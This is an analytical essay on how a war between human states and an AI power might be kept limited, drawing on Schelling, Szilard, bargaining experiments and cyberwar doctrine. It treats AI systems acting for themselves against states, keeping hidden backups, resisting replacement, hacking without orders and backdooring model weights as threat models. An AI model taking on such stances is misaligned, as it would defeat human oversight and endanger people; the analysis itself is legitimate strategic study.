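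Stored copies of an AI system have no good human equivalent. A city can't be backed up, but a trained AI system is largely a very big file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the system again. Destroying one copy out of ten therefore does the system almost no harm, while destroying the last copy ends it.

This makes copies poor hostages. Suppose there are ten copies, and a state has an independent 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all ten would be about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). With twenty copies, the chance would fall to about 12 percent. The state also couldn't be sure how many copies there were. A limited war depends on intermediate losses, but the state could threaten little between a trivial loss and total destruction.

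Human partners are the closest match. If an AI system needs technicians, and the state it is fighting can capture them, the two sides could exchange prisoners or agree to spare each other's people. But the technicians might be citizens of that state. The state would then be reluctant to threaten them, and would probably treat them as traitors rather than enemy civilians. Their value to the AI system would also fall as it learned to do their work with robots.

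The reply is therefore right that an AI system would have reasons to want a limited war. It is less convincing about how the two sides would match their losses. Losing the same amount of compute could be a setback for one side and a disaster for the other, and a state has nothing equivalent to a deleted copy.

### Making the two sides more alike

Goldstein proposes creating the missing similarities before a war. Developers could make AI systems structurally more like humans, perhaps with physical bodies, so that the systems would share more human vulnerabilities. They could also keep civilian and military AI clearly separate, and governments could give AI systems a territory.

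A division between civilian and military AI would let each side spare the other's civilian systems, but it would need a visible marker, like the red crosses on hospital roofs. Such a marker would be hard to trust because the same AI system can plan deliveries in the morning and missile strikes in the afternoon, with no change to the building. Merchant ships lost much of their protection in the Second World War as more of them carried guns, and a civilian AI system could switch to military work far faster than a shipyard can arm a ship. The division would be more believable if military systems ran on separate hardware that inspectors could visit. Even then, it would restrain an AI power only if that power cared what happened to its own civilian systems.

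Goldstein suggests a place such as Antarctica for the AI state's territory. A war could then be about its borders, and the armies would have an obvious place to stop. The founders would first have to deal with the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bars new territorial claims while it is in force.

A homeland might also make an AI system's threats easier to believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, though some people in France doubted that they would defend France. Countries are expected to fight for their own land even when the fight is hopeless, but they have to work to convince others that they will fight for a distant ally. An AI system that rents computers in forty countries has no homeland, so an enemy could attack any one site and reasonably hope that the system would move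 its work elsewhere instead of escalating.

Land would change this only if the AI system kept something there that it could not easily replace. If it had backups all over the world, losing Antarctica might be a minor nuisance. If it moved everything to Antarctica, it would have a homeland, but a few hundred missiles might be enough to destroy it. Territory restrains an AI system by making it easier to hurt, so the system has a good reason to refuse the territory.

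An empty territory also removes one reason governments hold back from using nuclear weapons, which is the number of people the weapons would kill. A state that could destroy its enemy's entire homeland without killing anyone might be more willing to try, and the AI system would know this.

### Szilard's price list

Goldstein's most specific idea comes from Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. According to Goldstein, Szilard proposed in a 1955 article that a country publish a "price list" of what it would destroy in return for particular acts of aggression. Goldstein suggests a list that matches each human city to a compute cluster, a large group of chips that work together. An AI system would then know before it attacked a city which cluster it stood to lose.

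Schelling described Szilard's original version in *Arms and Influence*. In it, if the Soviet Union invaded a country the United States had promised to protect, the United States would destroy a Soviet city of suitable size. Szilard accepted that the Soviets would probably destroy a similar American city in return. He thought American willingness to suffer this would be an impressive sign of resolve.

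In *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate*, a draft he prepared for friends to criticize, Szilard (1958) worked out how an atomic exchange might stay limited. In his example, the United States is about to use atomic weapons in a war over Turkey. Russia names ten American cities of between half a million and a million people and threatens to demolish one. It promises four weeks' warning so that everyone can leave, and says it will tolerate the loss of one Russian city of equal size.

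Szilard then supposed that the United States threatened to destroy two cities for every one it lost, while Russia kept to one for one. Russia destroys one city, and the United States destroys two. Russia destroys another to even the score, and the United States destroys two more, bringing Russia's losses to four. Each time Russia evens the score, the American reply doubles Russia's losses, which would reach 128 cities with the seventh reply. The exchange could stop only at a rate of one for one. Because two for one would end with every city in both countries destroyed, Szilard thought that Russia could safely ignore the threat.

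Retaliating city for city works only if both sides agree on which cities are equal. In Szilard's 1961 short story *The Voice of the Dolphins*, Russia threatens twelve American cities and insists on measuring size by population, not area. A day after Washington receives the threat, a research institute whose dolphins are smarter than people publishes the population of every American and Russian city to prevent arguments over which ones match. American pollsters then ask what the country should do if Russia destroys Rochester, New York. Of those with an opinion, 85 percent want to destroy only one Russian city, because if America destroyed a second, Russia would destroy another American city, which might be their own.

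### Pricing a city in computer chips

The dolphins had an easy job because they were comparing cities with cities. Pricing a city in compute is much harder. Take a city of 200,000 people, about the size of Rochester, in a country of 320 million. Suppose that it is at war with an AI system that has 10,000 megawatts of compute, measured by the electricity it uses, and that building a data center costs $40 million per megawatt. These are round numbers for illustration. There are at least three reasonable ways to set the price:

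| Basis for the price | Calculation | Price of the city |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal share of each side's total** | The city has 1/1,600 of the people, so it costs 1/1,600 of the compute | 6.25 megawatts |
| **Equal property** | $200,000 of property per person comes to $40 billion | 1,000 megawatts |
| **Value of the lives** | $10 million per life comes to $2 trillion | 50,000 megawatts |

The highest penalty for destroying a city is 8,000 times the lowest. If the AI system lost 6.25 megawatts of compute for each city, it could kill everyone in the country before it ran out. If it lost 1,000 megawatts per city, it would have none left after ten, and the list of penalties could not deter it from destroying an eleventh. At 50,000 megawatts, the penalty for the first city would be five times the compute the system has, so the state would have to answer any attack on a city with total war.

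If Szilard's four weeks of warning let everybody leave the city and let the AI system move its work to another data center, both sides would lose mainly property, and the middle price would look most natural. But if the AI system broke its word about the warning, or gave only an hour, the price would have to account for lives again. The price would also go out of date quickly, because new chips can do far more per megawatt than old ones, while a city's population changes slowly.

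Arbitrary values for cities could still work, as the thirty-eighth parallel did in Korea. If only one list of values were published, an AI system might expect the state to follow it because there was no other. But the state would publish a list that valued its cities by the number of people in them, and the AI system would publish one that valued them by their share of the population. Each would know the other's figures but have no particular reason to accept them. To get a single list, the two sides would have to agree on it before the war or find a mediator whose figures both would use.

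## The case that incentives will override any line

Even a single list of penalties that both sides agreed on might not protect a city. An AI power could look up the penalty for destroying it, decide that the gain was bigger, and accept the penalty. On this view, a line's salience does little to restrain a side that has a lot to gain by crossing it.

This case rests on two claims. The first is that enemies will not settle on an obvious line if it favors one of them. Economists have tested this with students and small sums of money. The second is that a side will break an existing limit when it would benefit from doing so, which depends on what it stands to lose afterward.

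### Ten cents and a famous building

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) first asked people to imagine trying to choose the same Chicago skyscraper as a stranger. The options were the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. The payoffs were hypothetical: both people would receive $100 if they matched and nothing otherwise. Ninety percent chose the Sears Tower, so two people paired at random would have matched 82 percent of the time.

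The experimenters then made one player's prize $101 at the Sears Tower and the other's $101 at the AT&T Building. The share choosing the Sears Tower fell to about 60 percent in both roles, even among players who would have earned more there, so a pair had a 52 percent chance of meeting. With a $10 difference, players did about as well as if they had chosen by tossing coins.

The paid version used the options X and Y. Crawford's lecture slides, *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models*, also give each player's choices, which are stranger than the overall matching rates reported earlier.

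| Prizes for a match | Chose X, among players who earn more on Y | Chose X, among players who earn more on X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5 each** | 76% (no difference in prizes) | 76% (no difference in prizes) | 64% |
| **$5 and $5.10** | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| **$5 and $6** | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| **$5 and $10** | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When ten cents were at stake, most players in both roles chose the option that favored the other person. When a dollar was at stake, most chose the option that favored themselves. In both cases, the two players usually failed to choose the same option.

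Crawford's explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. A player imagines an opponent who acts on impulse and chooses the option that pays the opponent more with probability *p*, slightly above one half. If the player earns more on Y and the opponent earns more on X, choosing X is worth 5*p* to the player and choosing Y is worth 5.10(1 − *p*). X is better if *p* is above 5.1/10.1, or about 0.505. When the bigger prize is $6, X is better only if *p* is above 6/11, or about 0.545. A player who puts *p* at 0.52 therefore chooses X when the prizes differ by ten cents and Y when they differ by a dollar. The explanation fits the results well, but only for a *p* in that narrow range, which the researchers worked out after seeing the results.

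van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked at the reasoning directly. They put 142 German students into teams of two and had each student write a message to persuade a teammate. With equal prizes, the chance that two teams' proposals would match was 93 percent. It fell to 49 percent when the prizes differed by four euro cents. Among the messages that considered what the other team might do, 49 of 56 started from the labels when the prizes were equal, but only 9 of 92 did so when the four cents were at stake. One student expected the other team to give in over such a small sum, and so proposed the option that favored the student's own team. The students had stopped using the obvious answer as a way to meet.

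### Why an unfair division sometimes works

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) reports a more hopeful result from the grid game that Xue and colleagues later used. In the simplest version, two discs lie on the grid, one near each player's base. Both players know what each disc is worth, and the rules give neither player a right to the nearer one. The later survey by Isoni and colleagues reports the share of the available money that pairs could expect to earn, compared with a layout in which neither disc was closer to either player.

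| Value of the two discs | One disc near each player | Neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| **6 and 5** | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| **8 and 3** | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| **10 and 1** | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The 6-and-5 game has the same stakes as the $6 version of X and Y, where players matched less often than they would have by chance. On the grid, more than three quarters of players claimed the nearer disc, including those whose nearer disc was worth less.

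The most likely reason is how the games present the choice. The X-Y instructions listed both players' prizes beside each option, so choosing an option meant choosing who would earn more. On the grid, players claimed objects, and a disc beside a player's base seems to belong to that player in a way the letter X does not. If this carries over to war, a line that connects each side to something it already holds should survive some unfairness better than a rule that is only easy to remember.

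Conflicting preferences over where to meet hurt coordination more than unequal prizes do. The survey describes a game in which one player got 17 and the other 4, whichever of two meeting points they both chose. These players matched less often than players with equal prizes, but more often than players who each preferred a different point. People can accept getting less when no other line would give them more, but enemies in a war can usually see a line that would.

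The layout was not decisive even when players could communicate. In a 2014 experiment by the same four economists, players had 90 seconds to make and withdraw claims on a shared screen. They tried first to leave no money unclaimed and then to keep the shares as equal as possible. The layout mostly affected who got the larger share when some inequality was unavoidable. In one lopsided game, the player nearer the more valuable discs averaged 10 percent more over 72 matches, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). Many pairs claimed the same disc until just before time ran out, when one player backed down.

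The economist Robert Sugden suggested that the superpowers may have tacitly conceded each other's spheres of influence. The United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Incentives explain both cases at least as well, since each side backed down where its enemy had stronger local forces.

The grid results indicate roughly where the pessimistic claim applies. An obvious division helped when one side got a fifth more than the other, helped a little at 8 to 3, and made almost no difference at 10 to 1. However, the players chose only once, while enemies at war face each other repeatedly, which gives a side that dislikes a line another reason to keep it.

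### When a limit survives temptation

Suppose a war is fought in rounds. Each side gets *r* in every round in which both observe a limit. A side that breaks the limit gets *b* once, while its enemy is still holding back, and then *w* in every later round of unlimited war. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the side puts on the next round compared with the present one. It reflects both the side's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

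Over the whole war, the two choices are worth:

- keeping the limit: *r* + *dr* + *d*²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − *d*)
- breaking it: *b* + *dw* + *d*²*w* + … = *b* + *dw*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that keeping the limit is at least as good when *r* ≥ *b*(1 − *d*) + *dw*, which rearranges to:

*d* ≥ (*b* − *r*)/(*b* − *w*)

If *r* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.1, as in the one-round game, but the payoff from attacking a restrained enemy rises to *b* = 0.7, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a clear line could do nothing in a single round. Over many rounds, the limit can hold if *d* is at least 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, restraint and a breach are both worth 0.8. A side with a *d* of 0.9 gets 4.0 from restraint and 1.6 from a breach. A side with a *d* of 0.3 gets about 0.57 from restraint and 0.74 from a breach, so it attacks.

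Punishing a violation with unlimited war forever would turn one misunderstanding into permanent disaster. Under a milder rule, the sides would fight without limits for a few rounds and then return to the limit. With these payoffs, one round of punishment is never quite enough. Two rounds are enough if *d* is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. The milder rule therefore requires the sides to care more about the future than permanent punishment does.

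Slow detection has a similar effect. If the victim takes an extra round to notice the breach, the attacker collects 0.7 twice, and the required *d* rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. This is one reason for the earlier test of whether both sides can see when someone crosses a line.

Meeting the condition makes a limit possible, but, as in the one-round game, the sides must still expect restraint from each other and settle on the same limit. Incentives determine which limits could last, and salience helps the sides choose among them.

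### A breach that could end the war

The calculation assumes that the victim survives to punish the attacker. Suppose instead that a breach has a chance *q* of winning the war outright, after which the winner gets everything, worth 1 in every later round. If the breach fails, unlimited war follows as before. The attacker's expected payoff in each later round rises from 0.1 to *q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which replaces *w*.

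| Chance that a breach wins the war | Weight on the next round needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 |
| **10%** | 0.59 |
| **20%** | 0.71 |
| **30%** | 0.91 |
| **One third or more** | No weight below 1 is enough |

At one third, the gamble yields as much per round as keeping to the limit, and the attacker also keeps the one-time gain, so neither patience nor a clear line helps preserve the limit any longer.

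Nuclear powers have kept the chance of winning outright low by building forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. An AI power may have nothing comparable. If one attack could disable most of its enemy's compute at once, the enemy might be unable to carry out its threats. Even if such an attack is impossible, one side's belief that it would work is enough for the limit to fail. A side with only a small chance of winning outright may still strike first if it thinks its enemy's chance is 40 percent, because it expects the enemy to break the limit soon.

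### Falling behind

The calculations so far also assume that restraint will be worth as much next year as it is today. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why this assumption matters. War destroys things, so two rational enemies should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they sometimes fail mainly because governments have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, and because they cannot always commit to keeping a deal.

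A numerical example illustrates the commitment problem. Two states dispute something worth 100 a year, and a war would leave each 10 a year worse off. They are evenly matched, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 a year from fighting now. Both states know that by next year one state's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent.

The rising state would then expect 90 − 10 = 80 a year from war, so it would never leave its weaker rival more than 20. Even if the rising state gave up the whole 100 this year and 20 in each of the next nine, the declining state would have 280 after ten years, compared with 400 from fighting now. Both states would be better off if the rising one could bind itself to an even split, but once it is stronger, nothing makes it keep the promise. This is why Fearon traced preventive war to the rising state's inability to commit, and not to its growth in power alone.

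The outcome depends on how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by two points a year, a split that followed the odds would give it 50, then 48, then 46, and so on, for a total of 410 over ten years. That is slightly more than it could expect from war. The rising state can compensate for a slow shift as it happens, but a sudden one is too big to compensate for in advance.

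Fast AI progress could shift power suddenly if a lead of a year or less came to decide which side would win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It concludes that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a preemptive war. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism behind preemptive wars and preventive wars, which states start because they are declining. A side that fears decline could also act short of war, such as by sabotaging its rival's AI projects.

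In the repeated game, a side that expects to fall behind has less reason to hold back now, because later rounds of restraint will be worth less to it. Suppose restraint is worth 0.4 now but only 0.2 a round from the next round on, while a war begun now would still be worth 0.1 a round. The weight the side must give later rounds for restraint to hold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If later rounds of restraint are worth 0.15, it rises to 0.86, and if they are worth 0.1 or less, restraint fails whatever the weight. Below 0.1, more patience makes war more attractive, as in the example of the two states, where only a side that looks several years ahead prefers to fight.

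This problem could be acute for a group of AI systems acting for itself. If the group expects people to retrain or replace it within months, it may see few later rounds. A promise of good treatment next year would mean little to it unless it cared what happened to its successors.

### Would binding promises replace obvious lines?

Fearon's problem would shrink if the rising side could prove it would keep its word. Some researchers think advanced AI systems could do this better than governments, for example by letting others inspect how they make decisions. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni builds a simple model of such bargaining, in which two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource.

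Before bargaining, each agent can commit to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. The program can depend on the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Each agent can also wait and think, commit only partially, or open and close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to.

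Alice and Bob start bargaining once each knows which program the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If their demands are incompatible, as when Alice has locked in 50 percent and Bob 70, each follows its program's instructions for failed bargaining, which may mean war.

A side can close a channel to gain an advantage. Bob gains from committing early to a demand for 70 percent only if Alice will see the commitment and give way. She may therefore refuse to look until she has made her own commitment, and Bob may do the same. If both do this, the commitments they meant to settle the dispute will bind them to fight.

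DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Fearon's worry about broken promises therefore doesn't arise for any commitment the agents manage to make, but they can still end up at war. DiGiovanni also doesn't assume that the agents form accurate expectations about each other's commitments. In Schelling's account, focal points provide those expectations.

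If both agents used Alice's program, neither could prove that the other would give in, and they would split the resource equally. This works because "half" means the same thing to both. In a war between a state and an AI system, "half" might mean half the compute, half the electricity or half of what each side had before, so two programs that both required half could still clash.

Conditional promises have the same weakness. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an AI system that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. Two such systems could escape the dilemma in a single round, which no obvious line could achieve alone. But if one promises to spare data centers on the condition that the other makes the identical promise, and the other makes the same kind of offer about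 power stations, neither condition is met and both fight. They would still need a focal point to settle on the same promise, even though they would no longer need one to trust it.

Another approach would make clashes less destructive without first settling who is right or what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies "safe Pareto improvements," which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two enemies might agree that if their demands clash, they will fight a small contest between machines and treat its result as that of a full war. The center accepts that AI systems or the people overseeing them may never adopt such arrangements, or may make promises that rule them out.

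*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarizes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that comes closest to removing the need for focal points. They constructed strategies for agents that can see enough of each other's decision-making. If all the agents adopt these strategies, each gets at least as much as it would from the peaceful deal it likes least. The agents could then fail to agree on the best deal and still avoid catastrophe.

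Enemies in a war would have good reason to refuse that much openness, because an opponent who can read a side's decision procedure can look for ways to defeat it. Each side would also have to prove that it had no hidden copy of the system following other orders. Human leaders cannot let an enemy inspect their minds. A faction that lets AI systems decide could show its enemy the systems, but its people might still be able to overrule them. For human-led states, commitments of this kind cannot replace a line that both sides can see.

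### Refusing limits on purpose

A side may also refuse limits before a war to keep its enemy afraid, as Schelling noted. This can benefit the side if it makes war much less likely. Suppose a government values peace at 0.5, a limited war at 0.4 and an unlimited war at 0.1. If it prepares limits and the chance of war is 20 percent, its expected value is 0.48. If it refuses all limits, it does better only if the chance of war falls below 5 percent, because, compared with peace, it loses four times as much in an unlimited war as in a limited one.

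The natural reply is that the two sides' interests converge once the fighting starts. The threat has failed by then, and the government that made it would get 0.4 with a limit and 0.1 without one. It should therefore look for a place to stop, even if it had firmly ruled this out beforehand. Its enemy can predict this, which makes the refusal less frightening.

The reply is right about motives, but a government that refused to discuss limits in peacetime will have no agreed channel and no proposed line when it suddenly wants both. If AI systems fight the war within hours, the government may not have time to improvise them.

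Binding commitments would weaken the reply further. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can decide before bargaining begins what it will do if bargaining fails, and an AI power could use this to commit itself to unlimited war. The threat would be more believable than one from a human leader, who can change his mind after the first day. If it failed to deter, the AI systems would carry it out even though both sides now wanted to stop. Their makers could include an exception for that case, but an enemy able to verify the commitment would also see the exception, which would weaken the threat.

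## Digital attack against physical attack

A rule of attacking only through computer networks is easy to state and remember, which makes it a promising focal point. But there are two ways to separate digital from physical attacks, and they classify some of the worst attacks differently.

### Code or damage

A limit that allows digital attacks but not physical ones can be defined by the means of attack or by its effects. Under the first definition, a side keeps the limit as long as it attacks only with code, whatever the code does, and breaks it when it first uses explosives. Under the second, a side can break the limit with code alone if it does the kind of damage that a physical attack would do.

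Suppose an AI power breaks into the control system of an enemy power station and destroys its generators. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that this is physically possible, when they wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. The attack on the station kills nobody but leaves it as useless as a missile strike would. If the attacker judges the limit on physical attack by the means used, it will think it has kept the limit and that the victim should reply through networks. But a victim that judges by effects will think the limit is already broken and that it may bomb a power station in return, so each side will believe that the other broke the limit first.

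If each side is equally likely to have either version in mind, the chance that both have the same one is 50 percent. That is the tipping point in the one-round game based on Goldstein's payoffs, so any further doubt about the enemy would make total war the better choice.

Lawyers mostly judge whether a cyberattack counts as a use of force by its effects. Kliem (2017), in *You can't cyber in here, this is the War Room!*, reported a growing consensus for this approach, though he rejected it. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) describes international lawyers as having converged on it. NATO says that a cyberattack on one member can trigger the alliance's duty of collective defense, but a commentary from the European Leadership Network found no serious discussion within the alliance of how severe the attack would have to be.

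In *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, the political scientists Farrell and Glaser (2017) doubt that people judge whether a response is escalation by its effects alone. They imagine a cyberattack that stops trading on the New York Stock Exchange for weeks. The United States replies by bombing the business district of the enemy's capital, hurting nobody and destroying property worth exactly what the cyberattack cost. Farrell and Glaser expect that other governments would see this as a serious escalation. But they don't think that people judge by the means alone either. If an enemy disabled a military radar with code and the victim bombed a similar military system, they suspect that few would call it escalation.

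Farrell and Glaser list five places where the line might fall. Applied to three network attacks, the five give different answers.

| Where the line falls | Closes a stock exchange | Destroys a power station, killing nobody | Shuts down a hospital, and patients die |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code or explosives** | Within the limit | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| **Physical damage or none** | Within the limit | Breach | Within the limit |
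| **Visible damage or hidden** | Probably within | Breach | Unclear |
| **Military or civilian target** | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| **Deaths or none** | Within the limit | Within the limit | Breach |

Schelling's commanders had one river. Here there are several, and an enemy who has kept to one of them may have crossed another.

Even a single government can want both versions. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, points out that American strategy needs a low threshold and a high one. The low one should let the United States operate inside enemy networks without provoking violent retaliation, which works best if everyone agrees that cyberattacks are different from physical attacks. The high one should deter enemies from a devastating cyberattack by threatening violent retaliation, which works best if everyone agrees that the two kinds of attack are not different.

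### What people think a cyberattack deserves

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment to test whether Americans judge an attack by its means or its effects. They described it on the political science site Good Authority before publishing the full results in 2019. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labor market, each read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States and said what retaliation they would support. The slides in Schneider (2018), *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, list nine scenarios, all involving a power plant. The attacker used code, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic loss, deaths or radioactive fallout.

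When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent supported airstrikes in return if the attacker had used code, 55 percent if it had used conventional weapons, and 62 percent if it had used a nuclear weapon. Support therefore varied with the means of attack even though the death toll was the same. But the 13-point gap between code and conventional weapons is only slightly larger than its margin of error, which would be around 12 points if the nine groups were about the same size, with roughly 120 people each. Kreps and Schneider did find across the experiment that people were less willing to retaliate for cyberattacks, though about four in ten still supported airstrikes when a cyberattack killed thousands.

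They offered several possible reasons for the gap. People may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, since none ever has. They may doubt that anyone could be sure who did it. The deaths would also come days later, when the water ran out, and without the terror of an explosion. If the first reason is right, the line between digital and physical attack may not survive the first deadly cyberattack, because people may stop being lenient once they have seen one.

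In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel professionally made television news reports of terrorist attacks on railways, some cyber and some conventional. When nobody died, people who saw a cyberattack were much less supportive of military retaliation than people who saw a conventional attack. When people died, the difference disappeared. The researchers traced support for retaliation to anger. A realistic news report may produce more anger than a paragraph of text, which could explain why they found no difference for deadly attacks although Kreps and Schneider did.

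Two later studies also suggest that people use both versions at once. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favor answering a cyberattack in kind. But they wanted harsher retaliation as the harm grew, and about as much for billions of dollars in losses as for several deaths, according to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*. In the other study, more than 1,000 people judged possible strikes in a war involving Japan and either Russia or China. They rated cyber operations and conventional strikes as the most acceptable kinds of force and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as the least acceptable, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* When people choose weapons for their own side, they apparently see a bigger gap between conventional strikes and these weapons than between cyber operations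 and conventional strikes.

All these surveys asked people what they wanted or would accept, whereas Schelling's players had to guess what someone else would choose. A person may feel that a cyberattack is milder than a bomb without knowing whether the enemy feels the same.

Leaders have sometimes acted as if there were a line between digital and physical attack. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes at the last moment, and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Kreps and Schneider also cite crisis war games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to respond with military force.

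### An agreement nobody wrote down

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think states have already settled on bounds through tacit bargaining. *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019) builds on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle," in which enemies fight hard inside limits that neither has formally accepted. In their account, the permitted range runs from doing nothing up to, but not including, operations with effects equal to those of an armed attack. The upper bound therefore depends on an operation's effects, and destroying the power station would exceed it.

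Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that states have a good reason to keep their cyber operations short of armed conflict. Because everyone is connected through networks, a state can reach valuable targets at any time and slowly add to its power without fighting a war. As evidence, they cite how rarely states have escalated from cyber operations to armed conflict. They don't claim that states agree on which operations below that threshold are acceptable. The United States has not accepted Chinese theft of trade secrets or Russian interference in its elections, and they expected rules to emerge from years of moves and countermoves.

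The most damaging criticism is that the record would look the same if there were no agreement. States may avoid destructive cyberattacks because such attacks are hard to carry out, because they get more from spying, or because they fear war in general. An article in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* mentions tacit bargaining as only one of many explanations for the calm, including others based on the nature of cyberspace and its tools. If enemies have held back because each relied on the other to do so, they have an expectation to fall back on in a war. But better tools, which AI may well provide, will end the restraint if it was due to poor tools.

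To show a real agreement, Fischerkeller and Harknett would need cases in which a state could have gained from a destructive attack but held back because it expected its enemy to do the same. Such cases are hard for outsiders to find because governments seldom reveal which attacks they decided against.

The theory also covers only competition short of armed conflict. For war, Fischerkeller and Harknett recommended deterrence and open bargaining over norms. The Institute for Defense Analyses warns against drawing any conclusions about cyber operations during a crisis from calm in ordinary cyber disputes. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that no two nuclear-armed equals have been through such a crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that in relative peace, a cyberattack can let a government vent pressure without violence, but that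 when war seems close, the value of surprise gives each side a reason to strike first.

### The line on the five tests

The two versions do differently on the tests drawn from gas, nuclear weapons, bombing and submarines.

| | By means: no physical weapons | By effects: no damage like that of a physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Differs in kind** | Yes | Partly, since death stands out but damage comes in degrees |
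| **Both see a crossing** | Usually | Often late, and with doubt about who did it |
| **Answer in kind** | Yes, if the victim's weapons can reach the attacker | Yes with bombs, less reliably with code |
| **Resists small steps** | Mostly | No |
| **Both gain** | Only if neither can win with code alone | Only if neither can win without doing damage |

A limit based on the means of attack works better than one based on the amount of damage, because means differ in kind. "No explosives" needs no further definition, much as "no gas" needed none. Some cases are unclear, such as jamming a radio signal or cutting an undersea cable, but they are few compared with the amounts of damage at which a limit could be set.

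It can be hard to tell whether a cyberattack or a bomb caused an explosion. When a blast and fire damaged Iran's nuclear site at Natanz in July 2020, some Iranian officials suspected a cyberattack, while other reports blamed a planted bomb. An enemy trying to keep to a limit based on whether attacks were digital or physical would not have known whether anyone had broken it.

Judging an attack by its effects is harder because the victim of a network attack may not know what happened. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz for months before anyone identified it. It also spread to many computers outside the Iranian nuclear program, though Farrell and Glaser note that it did no physical damage there. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and shut down computers at the shipping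 firm Maersk. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later. A victim that waits that long would struggle to make its retaliation look like a response to the attack. If the attacker was an AI system, it may also have acted without orders, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Farrell and Glaser see one advantage in doubt about who launched a digital attack, because a government that does not want to retaliate can pretend not to know. That is almost impossible after an airstrike. Pretending may keep one incident from turning into a war, but it also leaves the attacker unsure whether the victim tolerated the attack or did not notice it.

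Answering a cyberattack with another has worked at least once. After operatives linked to Iran broke into the control systems of Israel's civilian water supply in 2020, a cyberattack widely attributed to Israel disrupted a large Iranian port. But a victim may not have the right tool ready, and a tool built for one version of the enemy's software may not work on the next. Kreps and Schneider add that a country as dependent on computers as the United States may be unable to do equal digital harm to one like North Korea.

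A halt in digital attacks is also hard to see, because a side that has stopped may look exactly like one preparing its next attack. Schelling's army could propose a line by halting at it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union could watch American forces go on alert and later stand down. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) points out that most cyber forces need no visible mobilization, so a side that lowers its readiness has no obvious way to show it.

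### Winning without an explosion

For AI powers, the most valuable target may be the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours.

Stealing a copy of an enemy's AI model doesn't cross the line between digital and physical attack, whether that line is defined by the means used or the harm done. The thief uses no explosives, destroys nothing and kills nobody, and the owner still has the original. Yet if one side's lead in the war rests on having a better model, the theft could wipe out that lead within hours. The owner might find out only when the enemy's systems started to perform as well as its own.

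Corruption could be worse. An intruder who can change the weights might make a model slightly worse at finding submarines, or give it a hidden flaw that appears only in response to a chosen signal. The owner could restore a clean copy, but only after noticing the change and identifying which copies predate it. A state led by humans might lose its air defenses this way, while a faction that lets AI systems decide could lose control of its decisions, possibly to its enemy. For AI systems acting for themselves, the weights are most of what they are, so changing them could amount to death or a change of loyalty.

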